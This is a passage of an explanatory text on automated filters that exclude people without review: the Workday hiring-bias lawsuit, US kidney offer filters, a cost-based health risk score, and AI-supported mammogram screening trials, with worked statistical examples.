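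A year later, the plaintiffs asked for the applicant data. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request on 29 May 2026, a month before she denied the plaintiffs in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* their elusion figures. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain her reasons in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. A party has to hand over only what it controls, and Workday has no legal right to obtain its customers' data on demand. The exception for court orders did not change that. Yet some of the organisations the plaintiffs had subpoenaed were telling them to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate.

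Judge Beeler also denied the plaintiffs access to Workday's bias tests. She ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned the tests in a public fact sheet, but Beeler held that disclosing only their existence outside the lawsuit does not waive the privilege.

The company can therefore tell the press that it rigorously tests its products "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups", while the people who say the tools harmed them cannot see the results. The ruling follows ordinary principles of privilege, and without that protection some companies might test less. But it also gives companies a reason to route every test through their lawyers, as Maatman and colleagues, who work for a law firm, advise employers to do. Tests that only the lawyers can read may help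 the company repair the filter, but they can't reassure anyone else.

Beeler did order Workday, which uses its own hiring tools, to give the plaintiffs the workforce reports it prepares for the federal government. She considered them relevant to whether Workday knew of possible disparities. The reports cover only Workday's own workforce, so the plaintiffs will learn little from them about the hundreds of other employers.

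### The statistics and Workday's reply

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. They argued that the case is too expensive and complex for individuals to pursue alone (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). Unlike a collective, a class can include people who have not signed up.

Their experts report that rejection rates differed from the expected rates by more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. The motion also states that many rejections came quickly, and often at night or at weekends. These are one side's claims, and the court has not ruled on them.

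Eighteen standard deviations practically rules out chance. It doesn't show that the difference is large, because the figure grows with the number of applications. Suppose employers reject 91% of one group and 90% of another, with 500,000 applications in each. The standard deviation of the difference is

√(0.91 × 0.09 / 500,000 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 500,000) ≈ 0.0006

and a gap of 0.01 is about 17 times as large. With only 1,000 applications in each group, the same gap would be less than one standard deviation and nobody would notice it. A one-point gap across hundreds of thousands of applications can still cost thousands of people an interview, so it would matter. But a court also needs to know the rates themselves, and whether the gap remains when it compares applicants with similar qualifications for similar jobs.

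Workday replied on 10 November 2026 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says the three disputed features came from two companies, were trained on different data, and do nothing until a customer enables them, and that most customers have never used one of them, Candidate Skills Match. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained from the other side contained no ages, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

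Workday also asked Lin to break up the age collective, arguing that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 members, "there is no evidence" that its AI ever scored them. This may well be correct, but members cannot look up whether they were scored, because that depends on Workday's software and its customers' accounts. The filings also do not show that any particular member was not scored.

Its most interesting argument is that if applicants fare equally badly when the AI is switched off, the AI is probably not what is holding them back. The plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

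This is the right comparison to make, but these declarations are a poor basis for it. They describe what kind of answer people received rather than how often they received it, and they come from people who joined a lawsuit because employers kept rejecting them. Both groups of employers would be expected to look bad. A proper test would take the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at each employer and ask whether the gap is wider where the feature is on:

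| Hypothetical rejection rates | Over forty | Under forty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature off | 92% | 90% | 2 points |
| Feature on | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

In this invented example, the feature would be associated with three extra points. If the gap were two points in both rows, the plaintiffs would have to look for another cause, perhaps the knock-out questions or the recruiters. Comparing the same employers before and after they switched a feature on would be better still, because employers that enable AI features may differ from others in other ways.

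The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. If Lin breaks up the collective, Workday wants the members' claims dismissed but with each member still free to sue alone, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Probably few would do so, for the reason Hoff reports.

### Paired tests

An applicant can sometimes test a filter without seeing its records. In a paired test, someone submits two applications that differ in a single attribute and compares the results.

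In the best-known example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, sued iTutorGroup, a company that hired online tutors. The EEOC alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant was reportedly rejected, then reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details and was offered an interview. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000.

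One pair of applications was so informative because the alleged filter was a fixed rule, which always gives the same result for the same input. If only the date of birth changes and the outcome changes with it, there are few other explanations. She could also run the test while the company was still hiring.

A single pair is much weaker evidence about a system that ranks people. The second application arrives later, when there are different competitors and perhaps a different recruiter, and it may fail for either reason, so the tester needs many pairs. Suppose the tester submits 200, each with an older and a younger version of the same candidate. In 170 pairs, both versions get the same answer, so those pairs don't show which version the system prefers. In the other 30, only the younger version gets an interview 22 times, and only the older version eight times. If age made no difference,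 each of the 30 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.6% of the time.

Changing only one thing can also be difficult. Mobley's résumé lists 1995 as his graduation year. If he changed it to 2015 but left his work history alone, the dates would conflict, and if he shortened the history too, he would be testing age and experience together. Hughes's claim about health has the same problem, since an employment gap can be both a sign of illness and a real difference in recent experience.

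Outsiders may try to avoid these problems by running thousands of pairs of invented résumés through their own model that imitates the employer's. This may reveal a kind of bias worth looking for, but it can't show what the employer's system did with a real application unless both systems use the same model, settings and inputs. Even then, somebody must establish whether the recruiter acted on the score. Workday and its customers could run the pairs on the real system at little cost.

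### Advancing people the model is unsure about

Paired tests detect a filter that treats similar people differently, but they do not show whether the people it rejects would have been good at the job, which is known as the selective labels problem. One way to find out is to interview some of the applicants for whom the model's predictions are least certain.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) examined this approach in *Hiring as Exploration*. A conventional screening model ranks applicants by their estimated chance of success. An exploring algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty:

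priority = estimated chance + bonus for uncertainty

Suppose the model gives one applicant a 20% chance of success, with an uncertainty of two points because its data include many people like her. It gives another a 15% chance, with an uncertainty of ten points because the company has rarely interviewed people with his background. A conventional model ranks her higher. An exploring algorithm that adds the uncertainty to each estimate as a bonus scores her at 22 and him at 25, so he gets the interview. If people like him do well, their estimate rises. If they don't, the uncertainty shrinks and the algorithm stops choosing them, but their rejections are now based on evidence.

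The researchers tried both kinds of algorithm on a large company's past applications. The exploring algorithm selected a more diverse group of candidates than the company's recruiters had, and those candidates were more likely to be hired. The conventional model also improved the hiring rate but chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Because the test used past records, the researchers had to estimate how applicants the company never interviewed would have done.

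An employer that adopted the method would interview some people who probably won't get the job. In return, before choosing whom to hire, it would learn about some of the applicants it would otherwise exclude, which a yearly audit of the rejections cannot offer.

### Whether any remedy arrives in time

American rules on these systems mostly create evidence or liability, and none of the three described here requires a recruiter to review a rejected application. Regulations that took effect in California in October 2025 require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which would help a plaintiff establish what happened. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits and notice to candidates, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, a Connecticut law in force since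 1 October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

*Mobley* will not restore applicants to consideration for the jobs at issue either. Its hearing on group status will take place four years after Mobley sued, and some of his applications date from 2017. The plaintiffs also want an order stopping the alleged discrimination, but that could help only with future applications. Workday's Fetch feature can bring past applicants to a recruiter's attention when a new job opens, which is a kind of restoration, though for a different job. The plaintiffs object to Fetch as well, and recruiters still do not see the past applicants it does not suggest.

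A 2026 lawsuit against Eightfold, another maker of hiring software, could give applicants a remedy before a rejection takes effect, which none of the other rules described here does. The plaintiffs want the court to treat applicants' scores as consumer reports, the legal category that includes background checks. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that intends to reject someone because of a consumer report must first give the person a copy and an explanation of their rights. The person can then dispute mistakes.

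Eightfold contests the suit. The outcome depends largely on whether a company that scores applicants is compiling reports about them or supplying a tool that the employer uses to assess its own applications. The argument about Workday and the spreadsheet is similar. Even if the applicants win, a person could have a job added that the parser had missed, but could not easily dispute the weight that a model gave to it. The agency that issued the report generally has 30 days to investigate, and the employer does not have to hold the job open during that time.

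An employer can act faster than these procedures allow by sampling its rejections while the vacancy is still open. In the example with 600 applications, 405 were graded below "strong" and nobody read them. The recruiter could read 60 of these, chosen at random. If three deserved a telephone call, there would be about 20 such people among the 405, and she could lower the cut-off and read more applications before anyone made an offer. She should sample the 150 knock-outs separately, since a badly worded question is easy to correct and the people it removed can answer it again.

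## Kidney offers that patients and doctors never see

An employer can sample its rejected applications for as long as a vacancy stays open. A donated kidney allows much less time for review because it deteriorates with every hour outside a body. To place kidneys faster, software in the United States skips offers to hospitals that seem unlikely to accept them. The filter removes an option for a patient, who stays on the waiting list without learning that there was a kidney to consider, and the doctor on call usually does not learn of it either.

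### How a kidney reaches a patient

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), established by federal law, keeps the national waiting list and the computer system that matches donors with patients. When a donor's kidneys become available, the system ranks the compatible patients by factors such as waiting time, distance and how hard each patient is to match. The regional organisation that recovers the organs then works down this ranking. It sends each offer to the patient's transplant programme, the hospital team that accepts or declines it on the patient's behalf.

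Transplant programmes decline more than 99% of kidney offers, usually without telling the patient, according to *Patient and Provider Attitudes Toward Patient-Facing Kidney Organ Offer Reporting* (Husain, Rubenstein and colleagues, 2025). Programmes may decline an offer when they think the patient would do better to wait for a healthier kidney.

Each patient offered a kidney counts as a separate offer, so one kidney can produce hundreds of refusals. In a comment published in OPTN's *Optimizing Usage of Offer Filters* (2023), New England Donor Services, which recovers organs, said it had made over 210,000 offers in five months to place 397 kidneys, about 530 per kidney, and 78 of the kidneys still went unused. Programmes cited the time a kidney had spent or would spend in cold storage in over 57,000 refusals. The organisation blamed much of that time on having to ask programmes that would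 never take such kidneys. Nationally, the share of recovered kidneys that were not transplanted rose from under 20% in 2019 to around 28% in 2025, according to OPTN (2025).

### What an offer filter does

An offer filter is a fixed rule that applies to one programme. Hager and White (2023), in *Optimizing Usage of Offer Filters*, the briefing paper for the network's board, give an example that works like this:

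skip the offer if donor risk score > 50% AND distance > 250 nautical miles AND donor age > 60, UNLESS the patient is highly sensitised or perfectly matched

The system checks the filters each time the recovering organisation sends offers and enters a bypass code beside each patient it skips. In another of the paper's examples, the filters skip patients 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on the list, so the offers go only to patients 4, 6 and 8.

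Programmes also enter the kinds of donor they would accept for each patient. If a donor falls outside those limits, the patient does not appear on the list for that kidney, so a record of bypasses does not show every kidney the programme has ruled out.

### How the default model chooses what to skip

Programmes could use offer filters voluntarily from January 2022. On 26 June 2023 the board approved a policy of switching them on by default, as the policy notice from OPTN (2023) records, and the policy took effect on 14 November 2024. Every six months, the system does the following for each programme:

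1. It takes the programme's kidney offers from the past year. It keeps only donors whose kidneys another programme eventually transplanted, and ignores offers sent after a kidney had found its final taker.
2. It looks for combinations of donor characteristics and logistics, such as age and distance, for which the programme declined kidneys from at least 20 donors and transplanted none.
3. It turns these combinations into filters and switches them on.

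The pilots used recursive partitioning to find such combinations. This machine-learning method repeatedly splits past offers into groups to separate those a programme accepted from those it refused. It produces a rule that staff can read and edit.

The default filters do not apply to four groups of patients:

- highly sensitised patients, whose immune systems would probably react against the kidneys of more than 90% of donors
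- patients who are a perfect tissue match for the donor on the markers the network uses
- patients under 18
- patients whose need is medically urgent

Adult programmes get the filters automatically, while programmes that treat only children have to switch them on. No filter applies when the donor had HIV. A programme can remove a default filter, change the exemptions to it or write its own filters. It can also exempt an individual patient from all filters.

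The exemptions are needed because the model identifies the kinds of donor a programme has declined but has no information about patients. A programme may have turned down twenty older kidneys for patients in their forties, but a man of 70 who is doing badly on dialysis might reasonably want one. He belongs to none of the four exempt groups, so he depends on someone at the programme to exempt him.

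Twenty donors is also a small sample. If a programme would transplant 5% of kidneys of a certain type, the chance that it takes none from 20 donors is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The model searches through many combinations, so it will probably find some where the programme transplanted nothing by chance. The risk is presumably greatest at small programmes, which perform few transplants of any kind. OPTN's *Mandatory Usage of Offer Filters Workgroup Meeting Summary* (2022) reports that programmes for which the recommended filters removed a high share of donors were typically smaller. That could also be because small programmes are more selective.

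Past refusals don't always reflect a firm preference. In 2022 researchers at UNOS, the contractor that ran the matching system, sent simulated offers to 57 kidney surgeons and nephrologists over two weeks. Two of the ten offers in the second week repeated offers from the first, with only the names changed. About 20% of the doctors changed their decision on each repeated offer, according to UNOS's *Three studies examine offer acceptance practices*. A run of 20 refusals is better evidence of a preference than one, but doctors might have accepted some of those offers a week later.

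### The first pilot ran in shadow mode

The network ran the filters in shadow mode before letting them remove any offers. Between 17 June and 1 October 2019, 29 programmes chose filters but still received every offer. This let Toll, McGehee and colleagues (*Getting to Yes Faster*, 2020) count the accepted offers that the filters would have removed.

The programmes received 20,774 offers and accepted 700:

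| Filters | Offers they would have removed | Accepted offers among these | Share of removed offers | Share of all 700 acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the programmes chose | 1,950 | 11 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| All those the model suggested | 2,868 | 20 | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The fourth column is the false omission rate, if acceptance is the measure of a good offer. The filters did much better than chance, since 1,950 offers picked at random would have included about 66 acceptances. But the model had generated only filters that would have removed no accepted offers in the 2017–2018 data, and within four months in 2019 the programmes accepted 20 offers that those filters would have removed. Either some of the filters had matched no accepted offers in the earlier data by chance, or the programmes had changed.

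One limitation stated in the abstract is that a model based on historical offers cannot account for changes in practice. The abstract also reports that filters combining two conditions worked best. Filters with three conditions removed fewer donors and removed more accepted offers, and those with more than three removed very few donors.

Shadow mode is the most direct test of a filter because the filter does not affect the reviewers' decisions. Reviewers lose only the time the filter would have saved them. In this pilot, however, the test compared the filters with the programmes' own decisions, so removing any kidney that a programme had refused counted as correct. If a programme was too cautious and declined kidneys that would have helped its patients, a filter that matched its decisions would still have scored perfectly.

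### The second pilot removed offers

From 26 August to 2 December 2020, programmes could let the filters remove kidney offers, and 26 of the participating programmes switched on at least one. According to *Centers Avoided 67% of Kidney Offers* (Toll, McGehee and colleagues, 2021), these filters removed 206,933 of 308,335 offers, or 67%. The share ranged from 0% to 94% across programmes. Of the 91 filters in use, 49 exempted some patients.

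The programmes never answered the offers that the filters removed, so the researchers could not repeat the count from 2019 and looked at the number of transplants instead. Another abstract, *Kidney Programs Can Filter Off a Majority of Their Unwanted Organ Offers* (Toll, McGehee and colleagues, 2021), reports that transplants rose by 5.4% at the programmes using filters and fell by 3.1% at programmes outside the pilot. The change at the pilot programmes was not statistically significant. This abstract gives a slightly lower total of 304,245 offers, which makes the share removed 68%.

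This is reassuring about large harms, since a filter that removed two-thirds of offers, including many usable kidneys, would probably have reduced transplants. It is weaker evidence about individual patients, because a programme can perform the same number of transplants even if one patient misses a suitable kidney and another receives a different one a month later. The programmes also volunteered and chose their own filters, so they may have differed from the rest of the country in other ways.

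### Why the national figures cannot show what filters caused

By 31 March 2023, fourteen months into the voluntary rollout, 125 programmes had switched on at least one filter, and the filters had removed 23.6% of all kidney offers. By mid-April the total was over 11 million, UNOS reports. Hager and White compared the period with the one before it:

| Measure | Change after the rollout |
|---|---|
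| Kidney transplants | Up 11.6% |
| Recovered kidneys not used | From 24.7% to 26.8% |
| Time from first offer to acceptance | 36 minutes longer |
| Time in cold storage | 12 minutes longer |

These rows don't justify a conclusion for or against filters, because other things changed at the same time. The first row looks favorable to filters and the other three unfavorable.

The first two rows show one of these changes, a rise of about 15% in the number of kidneys recovered. Suppose the organisations recovered 1,000 kidneys before the rollout. At 24.7% non-use, surgeons transplanted 753 of them. An 11.6% increase brings that to 840, and if 840 is 73.2% of the kidneys recovered, the organisations must have recovered about 1,148. This increase in supply is the main reason both transplants and unused kidneys rose, and it probably had little to do with filters. If the extra kidneys came from older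 or sicker donors, they would also have been harder to place.

The choice of dates also matters. OPTN's *Optimizing Usage of Kidney Offer Filters*, an earlier slide presentation on the same proposal, reported that non-use fell from 26.7% to 25.5% after the rollout. Both documents give a p-value of .01, so chance is unlikely to explain either change, but this does not show that the filters were the cause. The starting figures differ by two percentage points, so the documents must have used different periods or definitions.

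The network switched on the default filters at all adult programmes on the same day, so there was no comparison group. It could have learned more by switching them on at a random half of programmes first and comparing the two halves for six months.

### The first six months of default filters

Default filters did not replace the ones programmes already had. Before the start date, OPTN (2024) explained that the system would add filters labelled as recommended, and that each programme would then need to keep, edit or remove them.

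The most recent monitoring figures, from a committee meeting on 25 September 2025, compare the six months before 14 November 2024 with the six months after it. OPTN (2025) reports that:

- the share of offers removed by filters rose from 17.6% to 26.8%
- programmes with active filters rose from 161 to 190
- the median time between the first and last offer of a donor's kidneys fell from 1.57 hours to 1.17
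- time in cold storage hardly changed
- the number of transplants rose, and most programmes stayed within 20% of their earlier volume

The committee was still waiting for the full report. These figures have the same weakness as the earlier ones, but the rise in filtering almost certainly came from the policy, though it may be smaller than it looks. The share of offers filtered was 17.6% before the default, down from 23.6% in the voluntary period, even though more programmes had active filters, so the two figures are probably based on different ways of counting offers.

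The saving of 24 minutes is also only a median. The mean time between first and last offer was 19.69 hours in June 2025, according to the other committee summary from OPTN (2025). A mean so far above the median implies that most kidneys are accepted quickly while a minority take very long. Filters are supposed to help that minority most, so separate figures for them would be more informative. The board paper promised such figures for donors whose kidneys were offered to more than 100 patients before someone accepted.

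The network's Kidney Transplantation Committee has considered a second set of filters for kidneys that are hard to place. In August 2025 it expected these to remove 32.1% of offers, on top of the 27% that the standard filters removed. Its data showed no disproportionate effect on patients by age, sensitisation, race, ethnicity or sex. Federal officials still objected at that point, partly because it was unclear which patients could safely receive these kidneys.

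### A filter built on past refusals

The default model assumes that a programme will continue to refuse the kinds of offers it has refused before. Once the filter is on, the programme no longer receives those offers, so it cannot show that it would now accept some of them. The American Society of Nephrology (2023), which represents kidney specialists, warned that this could leave programmes "trapped in amber". The network's own Data Advisory Committee asked how programmes could change these patterns if they wanted to.

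How serious this is depends on a detail that the policy's wording does not settle, which is whether a filtered offer counts as a declined one when the system builds the next set of filters. Suppose a programme declines kidneys from about 60 distant, older donors a year, and the system starts to filter them in November:

- If filtered offers count as declined, the system will find 60 refusals and no transplants every year, and will renew the filter indefinitely.
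- If they do not count, the system renews the filter in May on the strength of the previous summer's refusals. By the next November there are no refusals left in the past year's data, so the filter lapses. The programme then sees about 30 of these donors over six months and can either accept a kidney or decline them all and get the filter back.

The second version would work rather well, because it would regularly give every programme a chance to show that it had changed. The first would leave any change to the programme's own initiative.

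Exempt patients provide some evidence in either case. If the programme transplants one of these kidneys into a highly sensitised patient, the system should not recommend the same filter again until that transplant is more than a year old.

Re-evaluation every six months does not solve the problem by itself, because repeating the same calculation on data shaped by the system's own filter may give the same answer. The network first proposed three months but changed to six after programmes objected to the work and said that three months was too short to show a change in behaviour. In the committee's discussion, staff pointed out that a small programme's behaviour can change within a few offers when a surgeon joins or leaves (OPTN, 2023).

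Opting out is a better answer. After November 2024, many programmes switched off the recommended filters and used their own instead, and 47 of the 203 programmes that had filtered offers in both periods filtered a smaller share of donors in the second. Someone at each of these programmes evidently looked at the settings. But under the policy, the system generates and enables new filters every six months, whereas a security exclusion with an expiry date ends unless somebody acts. If a programme removes a filter because it hopes to accept older kidneys, but has not transplanted one by the next refresh, the filter may be turned back on. The system alerts programmes when their filters change, so they can remove it again.

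The nephrologists also worried about programmes whose surgeons disagree. If one of four surgeons accepts riskier kidneys, a filter might hold that surgeon to the standards of the other three. The no-transplant rule offers some protection, because a single transplant of such a kidney in the past year prevents the filter from being applied. It does not protect a surgeon who has just arrived or who was rarely on call when such kidneys became available.

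Some organisations that recover organs want to stop transplant programmes from opting out of filters. Their association argued that widespread opting out could undermine the policy, and asked for a timetable for making filters mandatory. Donor Network of Arizona proposed sanctions for programmes that modify their filters and then keep declining the offers the original filters would have removed. That would discourage programmes from experimenting, since a programme would probably decline several unfamiliar kidneys before accepting one. OPTN (2022) presented mandatory filters as an option that would include developing a pathway for programmes to show that their behaviour had changed. If filters become mandatory, that pathway will be a programme's only way to remove a filter that no longer matches the kidneys it would accept.

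One option is to let a random 5% of the filtered donors through, much as an exploring algorithm selects some applicants for interview because its predictions about them are uncertain. This would slightly delay a few kidneys. To avoid any delay, UNOS could instead use the platform from its simulated-offer study to show surgeons the records of recently filtered donors, mixed with ordinary ones, and ask which kidneys they would have accepted.

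### What programmes can see and what the metric leaves out

Unlike most filters in the earlier cases, this one keeps a good record of what it removes. The system logs each bypass automatically. Programmes can consult several reports, which The Alliance's *MPSC Metric* (2023) and the board paper describe:

- The Report of Organ Offers covers the past 180 days and includes the cases where a bypass occurred. The data are updated weekly.
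- The offer filter reports show how the filters affect the offers a programme receives. According to UNOS, the tool also shows kidneys that the filters kept from a programme and that others transplanted.
- The Offer Filters Explorer estimates what a possible filter would have removed from past offers.
- The CARE tool shows how kidneys that the programme refused have worked in patients elsewhere. It covers offers the programme received, so it may not include those that a filter skipped.

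A kidney that one programme skips often goes to a patient at another, and the network records how long it works. These records are especially useful because a programme can check whether the kidneys it filters out do well elsewhere. Lenders have no similar records for the loans they refuse. However, a kidney may do well elsewhere because the other hospital has more experience with such kidneys or chose a patient it suited better.

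These reports come too late to recover a particular kidney. A programme could ask for a skipped offer until another programme accepts the kidney, but its staff get no alert that the offer existed, so they can only change the filter for later donors. Sometimes a recovering organisation that is struggling to place a kidney telephones programmes directly. One surgeon told the Kidney Transplantation Committee that he had accepted kidneys this way after his own programme's coordinators had refused them. His account suggests that some of the refusals in the model's data were not surgeons' decisions.

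The main measure that outsiders use leaves bypassed offers out. Since July 2023, the network has monitored each programme's offer acceptance with this ratio:

(accepted offers + 2) / (expected acceptances + 2)

The expected number depends on the kidneys and patients, and a ratio below 1 means that the programme accepted fewer offers than expected. Suppose a programme accepts 10 offers and its expected number is 20. Its ratio, which is calculated after adding 2 to both numbers, is 12/22, or 0.55. The programme then filters out the types of kidney it never takes, which account for 8 of the 20 expected acceptances. Its ratio rises to 12/14, or 0.86, even though it still transplants the same 10 kidneys.

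This gives programmes a reason to adopt filters, which the people running the system at least partly welcome. The vice chair of OPTN's Operations and Safety Committee observed that programmes without filters will be at a disadvantage in their metrics (*Operations and Safety Committee Meeting Summary*, 2024). The acceptance ratio can also affect income, because a federal payment model called Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) pays hospitals partly according to it (Becker's Hospital Review, *CMS finalizes new kidney transplant model*). The model also rewards the number of transplants, so a programme that filtered out kidneys it could have used would score lower on that measure.

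The acceptance ratio therefore cannot be used to check the filters. None of the eleven additional measures in the board paper's monitoring plan counts the skipped offers that a programme would have wanted. The American Society of Nephrology has asked for each programme's acceptance rate to be published both with and without filters. In the example above, patients would see both 0.86 and 0.55.

### What patients learn

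The case for filters is strong when a programme would have refused the kidney anyway. Its patient loses nothing, staff avoid a pointless call at night, and a willing programme gets the kidney sooner and in better condition. The nephrology society accepts these benefits and adds that filters may prevent the common misconception that a kidney many programmes have refused must have something wrong with it.

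The society's main objection is that patients choosing where to register cannot tell what a centre's filters mean for them, and that the brochure the network proposed would not be enough. Two programmes may seem equally good even though one filters out most kidneys from older donors and the other accepts many of them. Someone who wants to leave dialysis quickly should probably choose the second, or register at both. Filters did not create this problem, since a programme could be just as cautious before they existed. They make it easier to solve, because a written rule is easier to publish than the habits of whichever surgeon is on call.

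The National Kidney Foundation wants programmes to discuss filters with patients during their evaluation and mention them in the letter confirming their place on the list. The University of California San Diego's transplant centre commented that programmes should be open about what they accept, but that patients need no special education about a tool for reviewing offers efficiently. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons wanted it made clear that patients could not select the filters themselves.

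In 2024, Husain and colleagues surveyed opinions on whether programmes should tell patients about offers the programmes decline. Of 755 patients, 64% wanted this information for themselves and 87% thought programmes should have to provide it, at least to those who ask. Among 107 kidney doctors and social workers, 73% favoured telling patients. But 20 of 26 programme directors (77%) opposed it, and 24 said their programme did not tell patients about declined offers. The other two did so only for selected offers.

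In their comments, directors mentioned the workload and the risk of flooding patients with information they could not interpret. Some patients had reservations too, and one was glad not to have known. The proportions are uncertain because only 9% of the invited directors and 5% of the invited patients replied. Even if the 26 directors who replied were a random sample, the true share opposed could be from about 58% to 89%. The patients who replied may well have been unusually interested in the subject.

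The final rule for the federal IOTA payment model, published in December 2024, does not require hospitals to tell patients how many organs the hospital declined on their behalf, or why, according to a statement quoted in Healio's *New federal model for increasing kidney transplants begins July 1* (2024). Such a requirement would have applied only to the hospitals in the model, which number 103 according to HFMA's *Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant* (2025).

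Any future reporting requirement would need to cover bypassed offers explicitly. If it mentioned only declined offers, a programme could shorten its reports to patients by filtering out more offers, which can also raise its acceptance ratio. A monthly list of every skipped kidney would be long and distressing, and the programme would have had good reason to avoid most of them. A summary might be more useful. It could explain the programme's filters in plain language and state how many kidneys they skipped for the patient in the past year and how many of those went to someone else.

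A patient who had this summary could ask the programme to turn on the "Do not apply kidney offer filters" setting in their waiting-list record. The programme would then receive every offer for that patient, even after the system refreshes the filters. The filters apply by default, and only the programme can change the setting.

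## Patients an algorithm rated low-risk

When a medical filter excludes a patient, investigators can follow that patient through hospital records or a disease registry, much as the kidney network can follow a skipped kidney to another patient. This method, called outcome linkage, may later show which exclusions were wrong. The selective labels problem is less severe here than in lending, because an illness usually develops whether or not software has flagged the patient.

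### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs, but have places for only some of them. Many buy software that scores patients and shows who should get a place. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used predictive model. It scored about 70 million Americans a year, according to slides on the study in SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*.

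At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. Other patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their own doctor, who could consider enrolling them. The software screened out everyone else.

The model was meant to find people who were going to get sick, and it used their future healthcare costs as the measure. Sick people tend to cost more, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs because Black patients had less access to care.

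Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes and kidney disease. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other lives far from a clinic and often goes without treatment, so her care costs $7,000. If the cut-off is $10,000, a model that predicts cost perfectly will select the first woman and exclude the second, and both predictions will match the next year's bills.

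An ordinary accuracy check would therefore have found little wrong, because the algorithm did predict costs accurately, according to the slides. Even with a random sample of the excluded patients, an auditor who checked only their later costs would have seen no problem. The mistake was the decision to predict costs, which somebody made before the software scored any patients.

The researchers could find the problem because they had scores and health records for everyone, including patients who were not selected. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The two groups should have been about equally ill if the score measured need. Records of the selected patients alone might have revealed a gap among those patients, but not how many sicker people were below the cut-off.

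Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They got the second figure by simulating swaps of healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until both groups were equally ill at the cut-off. Changing the prediction target had a smaller effect. In models the researchers trained themselves, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted cost and 26.7% if it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. One likely reason for the remaining difference is that a condition enters the records only when a doctor diagnoses it, so the recorded number also depends on access to care.

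The manufacturer worked with the researchers on a score that combined predictions of health and cost. In a test, combining them reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. These results describe the 2019 product, so a health system buying a similar score today can't assume it has either the old bias or the correction. The health system can repeat the comparison on its own patients if it keeps the scores of those it did not select.

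### Four ways to use AI on mammograms

In breast screening, women without symptoms have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, typically every two years or so. In most European programmes two radiologists read each one, and nearly all the images are normal. Machine-learning models can now score each image for signs of cancer. The effect of a low score depends on the design:

- AI adds a reader. In a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read every image, and any image above a set score went to a joint discussion even if both had passed it, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* recounts. A low score removed nothing.
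- AI replaces the second reader. A British trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing this, according to Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*. A radiologist still reads every image.
- AI decides between one reader and two. The Swedish MASAI trial used this design.
- AI decides between two readers and none. A Spanish trial called AITIC evaluated this one.

A low score keeps an image from ever reaching a person only in the last design. The third design removes a second opinion, which is a much smaller loss, although one radiologist can see some cancers that another misses.

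### MASAI: one reader instead of two

In the MASAI trial, researchers at four sites in south-west Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported breast cancer screening or the usual reading by two radiologists between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each image from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored below the top band, about nine in ten, and two read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more.

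The main question was how many interval cancers each group would have. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published the final results in January 2026:

| | AI-supported | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
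| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Sensitivity is the medical word for a filter's recall. (To a screening programme, a "recall" is an invitation to come back for more tests.) The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, so the first sensitivity figure is

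338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI design if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%, so the design passed fairly narrowly. The trial did not establish a reduction, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the counts but goes further than the statistics support. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer of the larger tumours (38 against 48), but these are also descriptive counts.

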